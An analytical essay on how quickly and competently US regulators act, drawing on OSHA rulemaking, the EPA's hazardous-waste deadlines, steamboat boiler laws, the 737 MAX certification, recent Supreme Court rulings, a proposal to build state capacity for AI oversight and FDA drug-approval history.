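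A median also doesn't show how long the slowest rules take. Agencies finished 46% of the Cato rules within a year, but 40 rules, or 11%, took more than five years. These figures exclude unfinished rules. In 1997, OSHA began working on a standard for silica, a dust that scars the lungs. It was still working on the standard when GAO published its report, and finished it in 2016.

A rule that restricts a profitable new technology will probably face determined opponents, as OSHA's rules do, so it is more likely to take several years than 401 days.

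### The ossification dispute

Many legal scholars argue that added procedure and court review have made agency rulemaking slow and rare, a problem they call ossification. OSHA's record seems to fit this account only in part. Most of the extra requirements it faces date from 1980 or later, and the experts GAO interviewed often blamed delays on them, as well as on changing priorities and strict court review. OSHA finished 24 significant standards in the 1980s, 23 in the 1990s and ten in the 2000s. But GAO saw no clear trend in speed, because the average time to finish a standard rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

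Yackee and Yackee tested across the whole government whether procedure delays rules. As The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* recounts, they found that rules needing White House review were finished faster than similar rules that didn't need it, after adjusting for factors such as agency budgets and legal deadlines. The other three procedural burdens they tested were also associated with faster completion. White House review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules still unfinished after about 21 months. The Yackees' suggested explanation is that agencies give more attention to rules that the White House will read.

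That study can't show how much procedure slows the work before a proposal, because it measures time only from the proposal onward. It also can't count rules that an agency never proposed because the process looked too difficult, and those rules are central to the claim that rulemaking has become rare.

In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), the law professor Richard Pierce replied to the Yackees' companion study of agencies in the Department of the Interior. He argued that most of that department's rules have low stakes, whereas ossification affects the small share of rules with large economic effects and powerful opponents. The Yackees' own results partly support him, since review was associated with delay among rules that had already stalled.

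Pierce is probably right that averages over thousands of routine rules reveal little about the few contested ones. But it is easier to show that contested rules are slow than to show that procedure slows them. These rules also tend to involve difficult science, well-funded opponents and political disagreement, and a case study of one slow rule can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of procedure.

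### Delay on purpose

Agencies also choose how quickly to make rules. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter describes her study of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. She found that agencies moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to oppose them, and that the complexity of the rules did not explain the difference. Potter concludes that officials delay rules until opposition is less likely, then hurry to finish them before that changes. Removing a procedural step would do little to speed up an agency that is waiting for the next election.

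OSHA's ergonomics standard, which dealt with injuries from repetitive or awkward work, shows how quickly an agency can move when its leaders want a rule. OSHA spent much of the 1990s preparing a proposal, published it in November 1999 and issued the final standard a year later. A typical standard has a team of about five people, but this one used nearly 50 staff from the standards office, half of the agency's economists and seven or eight lawyers, and work on other standards suffered. Congress then cancelled the ergonomics standard under a law that lets it overturn new rules.

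### Speed and defeat in court

Making a rule quickly saves little time if a judge throws it out. In *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, Carrigan and Mills (2019) studied economically significant rules that agencies sent to the White House as proposals between 2007 and 2010. They used the contacts named in each proposal to infer which kinds of staff, such as lawyers, economists and technical experts, had worked closely on it. They also recorded how long the agency took to finish the rule and whether a court later set any of it aside.

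Each additional kind of staff involved in a rule was associated with more than 30% fewer days to completion. Involving lawyers and economists from the start may spare an agency from rewriting a draft when they object later. But a rule that took one standard deviation less time was more than seven percentage points more likely to lose at least in part in court.

This correlation doesn't prove that haste is the cause. Congress tends to set deadlines for controversial subjects, for example, so the rushed rules could also be the ones likely to attract strong lawsuits. Still, OSHA's experience suggests that haste is a real danger. Its fastest standard in the thirty years GAO reviewed took 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck it down because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at its existing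 limit.

Even if haste causes more defeats in court, it can be worthwhile. After courts rejected its first attempts to limit benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard. If every defeat delayed a rule by that long, seven extra defeats in every hundred rules would add an average of about six months per rule (0.07 × 84 months), so hurrying would be worthwhile if it saved more than that. It would need to save less time when courts cancel only a small part of a rule, and more when the harm is growing, because the delay after a defeat then falls in the years when the harm is greatest.

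### Deadlines

Congress can write a deadline for the rule into the law. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) finds that about 8% of rulemakings have one, and that deadlines speed up rules by around 100 days on average. Agencies still finish more than a year after the deadline on average. The EPA missed 256 of the 338 Clean Air Act deadlines that GAO checked.

OSHA seems to have gained more from deadlines. Congress or a court set time frames for nine of its 58 standards, and those took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. In at least three of the nine cases, Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedure, so the deadline was not the only thing that sped up the work.

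A missed deadline makes it easier for people harmed by the delay to sue. A judge can then order the agency to act and set a new date, but can't write the rule. Judges rarely make allowances for a rule that an agency wrote in a hurry. Wu searched federal appeals court decisions and found only two out of 103 that might have done so. An official who expects a court to reject a careless rule, but only to set a new date for a late one, has good reason to miss the deadline.

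Wu suggests instead that courts reward agencies for finishing a rule on time by reviewing it less strictly. This would help an agency that wants to act but lacks staff. It would also let more bad rules survive, and Wu advises against it where the agency and Congress disagree strongly about what the rule should do. Another option is to give agencies more money. Congress gave many agencies deadlines without extra money, but the review deadlines for new medicines came with fees to pay for extra reviewers.

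### Hammers: the hazardous waste law of 1984

A statutory hammer is a default rule, written into a law, that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. Congress used hammers against the EPA after a long delay over hazardous waste. A 1976 law had given the agency 18 months to write the first rules for handling such waste. *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill 1991) recounts that the agency got little money for the work, missed the deadline, and issued the rules between 1980 and 1982 only after a lawsuit. Officials appointed by President Reagan then delayed further rules, and a scandal over favouritism damaged the agency's reputation.

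In November 1984 Congress set 76 new deadlines and attached "hammers" to eight of them, meaning consequences that would take effect automatically if the agency missed the date. The best-known hammer dealt with companies that buried hazardous waste or left it in open ponds. Its schedule, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gave the EPA five dates.

| Waste | Deadline | If the EPA did nothing |
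|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| Certain other wastes, such as strong acids and liquids containing cyanide or toxic metals | July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfills and ponds only at sites meeting the standards for new ones, and only if the producer certified that it had no practical alternative |
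| Second third | June 1989 | The same limits |
| All the rest | May 1990 | Ban on land disposal |

Companies usually benefit when a rule that will restrict them is delayed. Here, though, a late rule would have left many of them with no legal way to bury their waste, so they had a reason to want the EPA to finish on time. If it did, they could keep using landfills after treating the waste to make it less dangerous.

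The EPA met the first two deadlines. It issued the last of the five rules on 8 May 1990, the day of the final deadline. EPA (1990) estimated that complying with that rule would cost $350 million to $440 million a year. Companies that could not yet find anyone to treat their waste could get up to two more years to comply.

GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) found that, of the deadlines that had passed by April 1988, the EPA had met three of the four with hammers but only 24 of the 62 without. It nearly met the fourth hammer deadline, having decided 147 of 150 exemption requests. Four cases are too few to measure the effect of hammers, and Congress may have put them on tasks that the EPA would have done first anyway.

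The EPA had six months to set treatment standards for each waste it added to its list after 1984, but these wastes faced no automatic ban if the agency was late. It missed the deadlines, an environmental group sued, and the agency issued the overdue standards in four stages between 1991 and 1998, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. Because the same agency was doing much the same job, this comparison makes it more likely that the threat of an automatic ban made a difference for other wastes.

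But the hammers also drew staff away from work that had no deadline. The EPA estimated that about 2,500 waste sites might be leaking, and it had made very little progress in getting them cleaned up. GAO warned that the contamination could get worse in the meantime and leave taxpayers paying for some of the cleanup. The official in charge of the waste programme said the deadlines had made it harder to respond to new priorities.

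The rule issued on the last day also had legal flaws. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld much of it but rejected several parts, including one that let companies simply dilute wastes that catch fire easily (Environmental Law Reporter, *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA*, 1992). The court allowed dilution for some corrosive wastes partly because it deferred to the EPA's reading of the law. It could not defer in the same way today.

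A hammer sets a default that takes effect if a regulator misses its deadline, so it can work only as well as that default. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the regulator's own draft would become final if it missed a two-year deadline. With a default like that, anyone who likes the draft gains from delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* cites a study of hammers that found officials neglected other duties and had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

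In 1984 Congress could choose a strict default because it already knew that buried waste was leaking and that companies could treat waste before burying it. Legislators seldom know that much about a new technology. If they make a ban the default and the agency is late, the ban could stop a harmless product. A sunset clause has the opposite default, since the rule ends if nobody acts.

### Emergency and interim rules

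Some laws let an agency act first and go through the full procedure later. OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once if workers face grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them. The agency then has six months to replace it with a permanent standard, which normally takes years to make.

OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or overturned all or part of five. The last standard lowered the limit for asbestos exposure. OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths, but a court found the estimate too uncertain and thought that better enforcement of the existing limit could achieve much of the benefit. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the Covid-19 pandemic. In November 2021 it ordered large employers to require vaccination or regular testing, but the Supreme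 Court blocked the order in January 2022.

The agency that regulates mines had a better record. When GAO reported, the agency had issued five emergency standards since 1987, and nobody had challenged them in court. It deals with a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, which may make it easier to prove that a danger is urgent. It also faces a less demanding test if someone sues.

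Any agency can skip the proposal stage if it has what the law calls good cause, such as an emergency. It often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. GAO examined major rules that agencies issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 55 of these rules in response to Covid-19 and cited good cause for 41. They asked for comments on 99% of the interim final rules, but comments sent after a rule takes effect can't prevent early mistakes. Only 66% of all the rules GAO reviewed came with information about their economic effects.

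Agencies also use exemptions when there is no emergency. *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (Raso, 2019) found that agencies avoided the usual procedures for more than 90% of rules when a lawsuit was unlikely. This saves time on minor rules, but people who can't afford to sue may lose their chance to comment. The shortcut is poorly suited to rules against a profitable technology, since the companies they restrict can afford lawyers.

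An agency can sometimes act without a new rule. American employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and OSHA used this duty to cite Walmart after a crowd of shoppers trampled an employee to death in 2008. But OSHA has to show that the industry already recognises the hazard, which is difficult when the hazard is new.

### Drafting rules with AI

Some US officials hope to save time by having AI write the rules. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that a White House cost-cutting team had built an AI tool to pick out regulations for repeal, and that the housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing.

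The department's top lawyer said that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The lawyer also said the department did not need a very good rule, adding, "We want good enough" (Engadget, 2026, *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*). A court may disagree about what is good enough, and it will examine the agency's reasons, so officials need to understand and be able to defend whatever the model wrote.

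Faster drafting alone would not save much time on a contested rule. If drafting took nine of the 93 months that an OSHA standard needs on average, and AI did it in a tenth of the time, the total would fall to about 85 months. AI could save more time by speeding up the research, for example by reviewing thousands of studies or estimating costs for each industry. But someone would still have to measure the dust in a foundry, the public would still need time to comment, and AI would not shorten the delay when an agency is waiting for a friendlier Congress.

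AI could also help agencies read comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Software can group identical letters so that staff read each argument once. But it could also cause staff to miss an unusual comment, such as an engineer's warning about a dangerous mistake in the draft. Agencies have to answer every significant objection, so missing that comment could produce a bad rule that loses in court. Companies can use the same technology to write longer comments and find more weaknesses to sue over, which could use up some of the time that agencies save.

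## What a competent regulator needs

Two agencies can follow the same procedure and produce very different results because they differ in policymaking capacity. One may have engineers who notice when a company's safety claim is wrong, while the other has to take the company's word for it. A regulator needs staff, information, money, legal authority, and independence from both industry and short-term politics. There is no single accepted index of capacity, but outsiders can roughly measure each of these five parts.

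| Part | How to measure it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Qualifications, vacancies, turnover, pay compared with industry | Officials can't tell a sound safety case from a weak one |
| Information | What companies must hand over and how soon; whether the agency can run its own tests | Officials learn of a danger from the accident |
| Money | Budget compared with the size of the industry; backlogs | Inspections become rare or hasty |
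| Legal authority | Powers to inspect, set rules and stop sales; how often courts uphold them | Officials see the danger but can only give advice |
| Independence | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss officials; how often managers overrule technical staff | Decisions follow company or party interests instead of the evidence |

Staff numbers and court wins can be misleading measures of a regulator's competence. An agency with many inspectors may have bad ones, and an agency that wins every lawsuit may be avoiding difficult cases. Strength in one area also rarely makes up for a gap in another. Excellent engineers can do little if a company is allowed to keep its test results secret, and officials who can't tell which products are unsafe can make little use of the power to ban them.

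### Steamboat boilers

The first federal safety regulation in the United States dealt with steamboats. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why boilers so often burst at or near docks. Crews kept up steam during a stop to save time, but the boilers' water pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

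In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into hydrogen and exploded. They finished in 1836, but the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of their report, and few people who worked on the rivers knew of it.

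After the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* in July. Federal judges would appoint boiler inspectors when boat owners asked for them. An inspector had to be "skilled and competent" and have no stake in making boilers or engines, but the law specified no test of his skill. He gave his opinion on whether the boiler was sound, and the owner paid him $5.

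That fee was the inspector's only income from the job, so he depended on the people he was inspecting. According to Langlois and colleagues, inspections were often careless or fraudulent, and even a thorough visual inspection was almost useless without a pressure test. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

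In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a professional inspectorate for passenger boats. Each main port got two inspectors, one with practical knowledge of ships and the other of boilers. Once a year they had to test each boiler by pumping in water, usually to one and a half times the pressure they would allow in use. If they refused to certify a boat, they had to give their reasons in writing. The government now paid for inspections. According to Mystic Seaport Museum's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the President appointed nine supervisors, and the district inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots.

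Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' estimates of travel by their death rates gives the number of people killed by boiler explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries. The table leaves out 1838, when 282 people died and the first law passed mid-year.

| Period | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–37, before the first law | 453 | 65 | 189 |
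| 1839–45, under the first law | 450 | 64 | 77 |
| 1846–52, under the first law | 1,107 | 158 | 101 |
| 1853–60, under the second law | 578 | 72 | 28 |

Yearly deaths barely changed in the first seven years after the 1838 law, then more than doubled as traffic grew. The risk per mile fell, but it was already falling before the law, and Langlois and colleagues found no separate effect of the law after accounting for that trend.

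The evidence for the 1852 law is better. Deaths fell from 1,191 in the eight years before it took effect to 578 in the eight years after, although people travelled 72% more miles. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but there were 47. The yearly gap between the projected and actual numbers shrank from about 17 explosions in 1853 to about four in 1860, so the law may have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

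Other changes came at about the same time. In the years just before 1852, more boats adopted better gauges and a pump that kept working while the boat was docked. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study. Langlois and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in explosions in 1848 or 1850 and found none, which favours the law as the explanation. But a pump that spread gradually might not cause a sudden drop, and they had only eight years of data after the law. They suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules.

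The new inspectorate also had its failures. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a dispute with working engineers over a safety device that the Treasury had introduced. Steamboats also remained dangerous even with safer boilers. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 deaths that year, 80 of them caused by explosions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

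The US Federal Aviation Administration has far more legal power than the steamboat inspectors of 1838. It must approve the design of a new airliner before the plane can carry passengers, and it can ground a whole fleet. But it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

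The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

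Official investigations found that the FAA had too few staff and too little knowledge. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but had delegated 79 of 91 by late 2016. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA office supervising Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegation programme. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

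Boeing had also failed to pass on important facts. In 2016 it made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

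Those employees had divided loyalties because Boeing paid them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

Good analysis did not always lead to action. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

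The FAA had delegated work for decades before the crashes, and US airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, so delegation alone doesn't explain them. Delegation depends on supervisors who understand the technology well enough to know which decisions they should keep. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and made manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems.

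### Evidence on staff

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the quality of a regulator's staff matters most when the technology is new. Regulators then seldom understand the causes of harm well enough to prescribe exact precautions. They may instead use management-based regulation, which requires each company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. One study he cites found that factories in US states with such rules for toxic pollution reduced their pollution more than factories elsewhere, at least for the first six years.

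This approach requires less knowledge to write the rule but more judgment to enforce it. An inspector can easily check that a plan exists, but needs expertise to notice that it leaves out the most likely accident. Coglianese warns that the plans can become empty paperwork over time. He also wants regulators to have better computers and data, but thinks people matter more, including their ability to build trust with companies and the public. The 737 MAX fits his argument well, though a few cases aren't enough to tell how much an agency would gain from hiring better staff.

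Liu (2024), in *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies*, combined the career histories of federal rulemakers with the progress of their rules from 1999 to 2023. Officials with no experience outside the federal government were predicted to finish a little over 70% of the rules they proposed, compared with 80% to 90% for those with the most outside experience. The rate of unexpected events, such as delays and withdrawn rules, fell from about 10% to under 5% with more outside experience. Longer experience inside government made no such difference.

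The pattern may exist because agencies give easier rules to people with outside experience. Liu found much the same result when he compared rules that were alike in several measurable ways, but he does not claim that the experience caused it. A finished rule may also be a bad one, since an official who used to work in an industry may know how to write a workable rule or may write one that the industry has little reason to oppose. Still, the figures suggest that agencies should recruit more widely, from state governments and campaign groups as well as companies.

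Recruiting takes money, and companies in a fast-growing industry can pay far more than the civil service. Industry fees help pay for medicine reviews in the United States, for example, but such fees can also make an agency depend on the companies it regulates.

### Expertise in Congress

Legislators need expert advice too, because they decide what powers and money an agency gets. In 1972 Congress created its own source, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA produced about 750 studies, and a board of six Democrats and six Republicans from both chambers oversaw its work. In 1983 it described alternatives to burying hazardous waste, a year before Congress used statutory hammers to restrict the practice.

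A new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. The majority had promised to cut spending, including Congress's own. Critics said that OTA's studies often took too long to affect votes and repeated work that others could do. Some Republicans also resented it for questioning President Reagan's missile defence programme.

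Other bodies have taken over part of OTA's work. GAO began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, the National Academies carry out longer studies, and fellowships place scientists in congressional offices. Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration to review the gap, and in 2019 the academy recommended strengthening the existing bodies instead of reviving OTA.

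Congress therefore has more technical advice than OTA's closure alone would suggest. But it no longer has a board of legislators from both parties who choose what to study and have a reason to read the results. Nobody has measured how much this loss has worsened its laws, and Congress was often slow to regulate even while OTA existed.

### What courts now allow

Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear law means rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that many unclear terms raise technical questions that experts are better placed to answer, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. The majority replied that interpreting laws is a judge's job, and that judges can still learn from an agency's experience. An agency's reading may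 be especially informative when it rests on facts within its expertise.

Agencies also keep the discretion Congress has given them, though courts check that they stay within its limits and reason properly. Judges still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices less strictly than its reading of the law, and earlier decisions that upheld particular rules remain in force. The change matters most when an agency wants to apply an old law to a product Congress did not foresee. A reasonable reading of that law may no longer be enough, so the agency may need a new one.

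### Who can dismiss the regulator

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reduced the independence of American regulators. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, although the law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

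The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. Executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Fed governor Lisa Cook could keep her job while her lawsuit continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

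The ruling has little direct effect on the EPA or OSHA, because presidents could already dismiss their heads. It matters more for bodies such as the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that Congress had designed such agencies to make nonpartisan decisions based on technical knowledge (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

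Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, doubted that the design had ever worked as intended. He pointed to William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 case. Humphrey seems to have owed his job mainly to loyalty to the Republican Party, and he had close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. His career shows that protection from dismissal doesn't guarantee expertise or prevent industry influence. But officials who can be dismissed for unwelcome decisions have one more reason to avoid making them.

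Congress could require a commission to have some votes from both parties before it acts, though the Congressional Research Service notes that this could slow an agency or stop it from acting. The Court's majority accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its work, as long as they do not exercise executive power. An office like OTA could therefore be independent, but it could only investigate and advise. The Court left unclear how far the President can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials, including the technical staff on whom agencies depend.

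### Capacity first, rules later?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments prepare to regulate advanced AI without yet imposing much regulation. It assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what form AI will take or which rules would help. It also assumes that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years. If these assumptions are right, a government that starts hiring only once the danger is obvious will be too late, but detailed rules written today may not fit the technology that arrives.

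They want companies to report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, more government testing of AI models, and better security against theft. They consider hiring the most important step and want governments to employ more experts than their current work requires. The United States could also keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency.

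Most of these measures would require little of companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also say governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That reasoning could justify almost any scheme, including several that compete for the same few experts. Hiring a few hundred specialists would be worth considering even on much more modest assumptions.

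One objection is that people continue to be harmed while a government prepares. On the western rivers, boiler explosions killed 1,557 people between 1839 and 1852. The Franklin Institute had recommended regular pressure tests in 1836, so Congress could have required them in its first law. When a cheap and effective precaution is already known, there is little reason to delay requiring it. Rules can also build capacity, because inspectors gain experience by enforcing them.

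Winter and Bullock's approach is better suited to dangers that nobody yet understands, if the government can still stop the harm once it understands them. They accept that imminent danger would justify stronger rules, but concede that people may disagree about when danger is imminent.

A well-informed agency may also lack the power to act. The Franklin Institute knew more about boilers than any inspector, but it could not order a boat to stay in port. Winter and Bullock include flexible legal powers in their strategy and suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, but most of their detailed proposals concern information and staff. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use such powers to punish its opponents.

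There is good reason to keep emergency powers narrow, but having none would also be risky. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Passing a law, like hiring experts, can take too long to leave until an emergency. Congress could authorize an agency in advance to delay a product's release for a few months if tests find a specified danger, and let the company challenge the decision in court. The FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX after its first crash shows that officials might not use such a power, so the law could also require them to publish their reasons when they decide not to.

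More capacity could also benefit the companies being regulated, because the specialists an agency most needs often come from those companies and may hope to return to them. Winter and Bullock's reserve of private-sector experts would make this problem worse if its members advised on their own employers. A government can reduce the risk by paying its experts itself, keeping them off cases involving recent employers, and publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check their work. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since some Boeing employees knew about problems that the FAA did not.

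Political control is harder to guard against. A president who can dismiss an agency's head can also direct its capacity to good or bad purposes. Winter and Bullock rely partly on Congress to prevent abuse. That will work only if its members have enough expert help of their own to understand what the agency is doing.

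## Speed and accuracy in US drug approval

Drug approvals provide the best evidence on how a regulator's speed affects its accuracy. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States, and the agency records the dates of each application and approval. If a drug later proves dangerous, its maker may withdraw it, or the FDA may require a boxed warning, the most serious kind a label can carry. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of similar decisions and count how many went wrong.

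This method can be used to find missed harms but not the harm caused by delay. When the FDA delays a good drug, people die of the disease they already had and nobody files a report, so economists estimate those losses using models or data from countries where the drug went on sale sooner.

### Two disasters and two laws

The first federal drug law, in 1906, banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, according to History News Network's *Don't limit the powers of the FDA*. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the liquid contained alcohol, when it had none.

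Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the manufacturer could usually start selling the drug.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had just joined the FDA, thought the safety data were inadequate. She repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. By the end of 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, although the company had given tablets to more than a thousand US doctors in loosely run trials.

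The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, ended automatic approval and required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, and it made drugs much more expensive to develop.

### The charge of delay

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had harmed patients more than it helped them. Companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from before the law to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market. It predicted that about 41 a year would have kept appearing without the law, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He allowed for the useless drugs that the law had kept off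 the market, but still estimated a net loss to patients equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their medicines.

His method had serious weaknesses. He fitted his model to data from a boom in antibiotics, tranquillisers and hormones, and the number of new drugs had begun to fall before Congress acted. He also counted minor variations on existing drugs the same as breakthroughs. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law must therefore have caused much of the fall, though the law could explain why it was steeper in the United States. Britain had tightened its own safety checks after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate how much regulation contributed to the fall.

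William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called the gap with Europe the "drug lag". Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs went on sale in Britain but not the United States as the other way round. Wardell estimated that one of the drugs missing from the US market, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The lag protected some American patients from this harm, but others died because they had to wait for similar drugs that didn't have this side effect and did turn out to save lives after heart attacks.

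Critics also pointed to misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. The FDA approved it in December 1988, but patients in some other countries could get it as early as 1985, according to Econlib (2017). The lawyer Sam Kazman estimated that the FDA's nine-and-a-half-month review led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths, based on a figure of 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year from such ulcers. His estimate holds only if nearly everyone at risk would have started taking the drug as soon as it went on sale, so the real number must have been much lower.

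FDA officials had personal reasons to be slow. Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

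AIDS activists drew attention to the harm caused by slow drug approval. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in less than four months, but dying patients had nothing else to try. In 1992, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, and confirm the benefit later.

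### Money and deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the FDA more money and set deadlines for its reviews. Companies would pay a fee with each application, at first $100,000 for one with clinical data. In return, the FDA would aim to answer 90% of applications on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which are expected to improve significantly on existing treatments, and 12 months (later ten) for standard ones. If the FDA missed these targets, it risked losing the fees when the law came up for renewal. By 2002, fees covered 47% of the cost of reviewing drugs.

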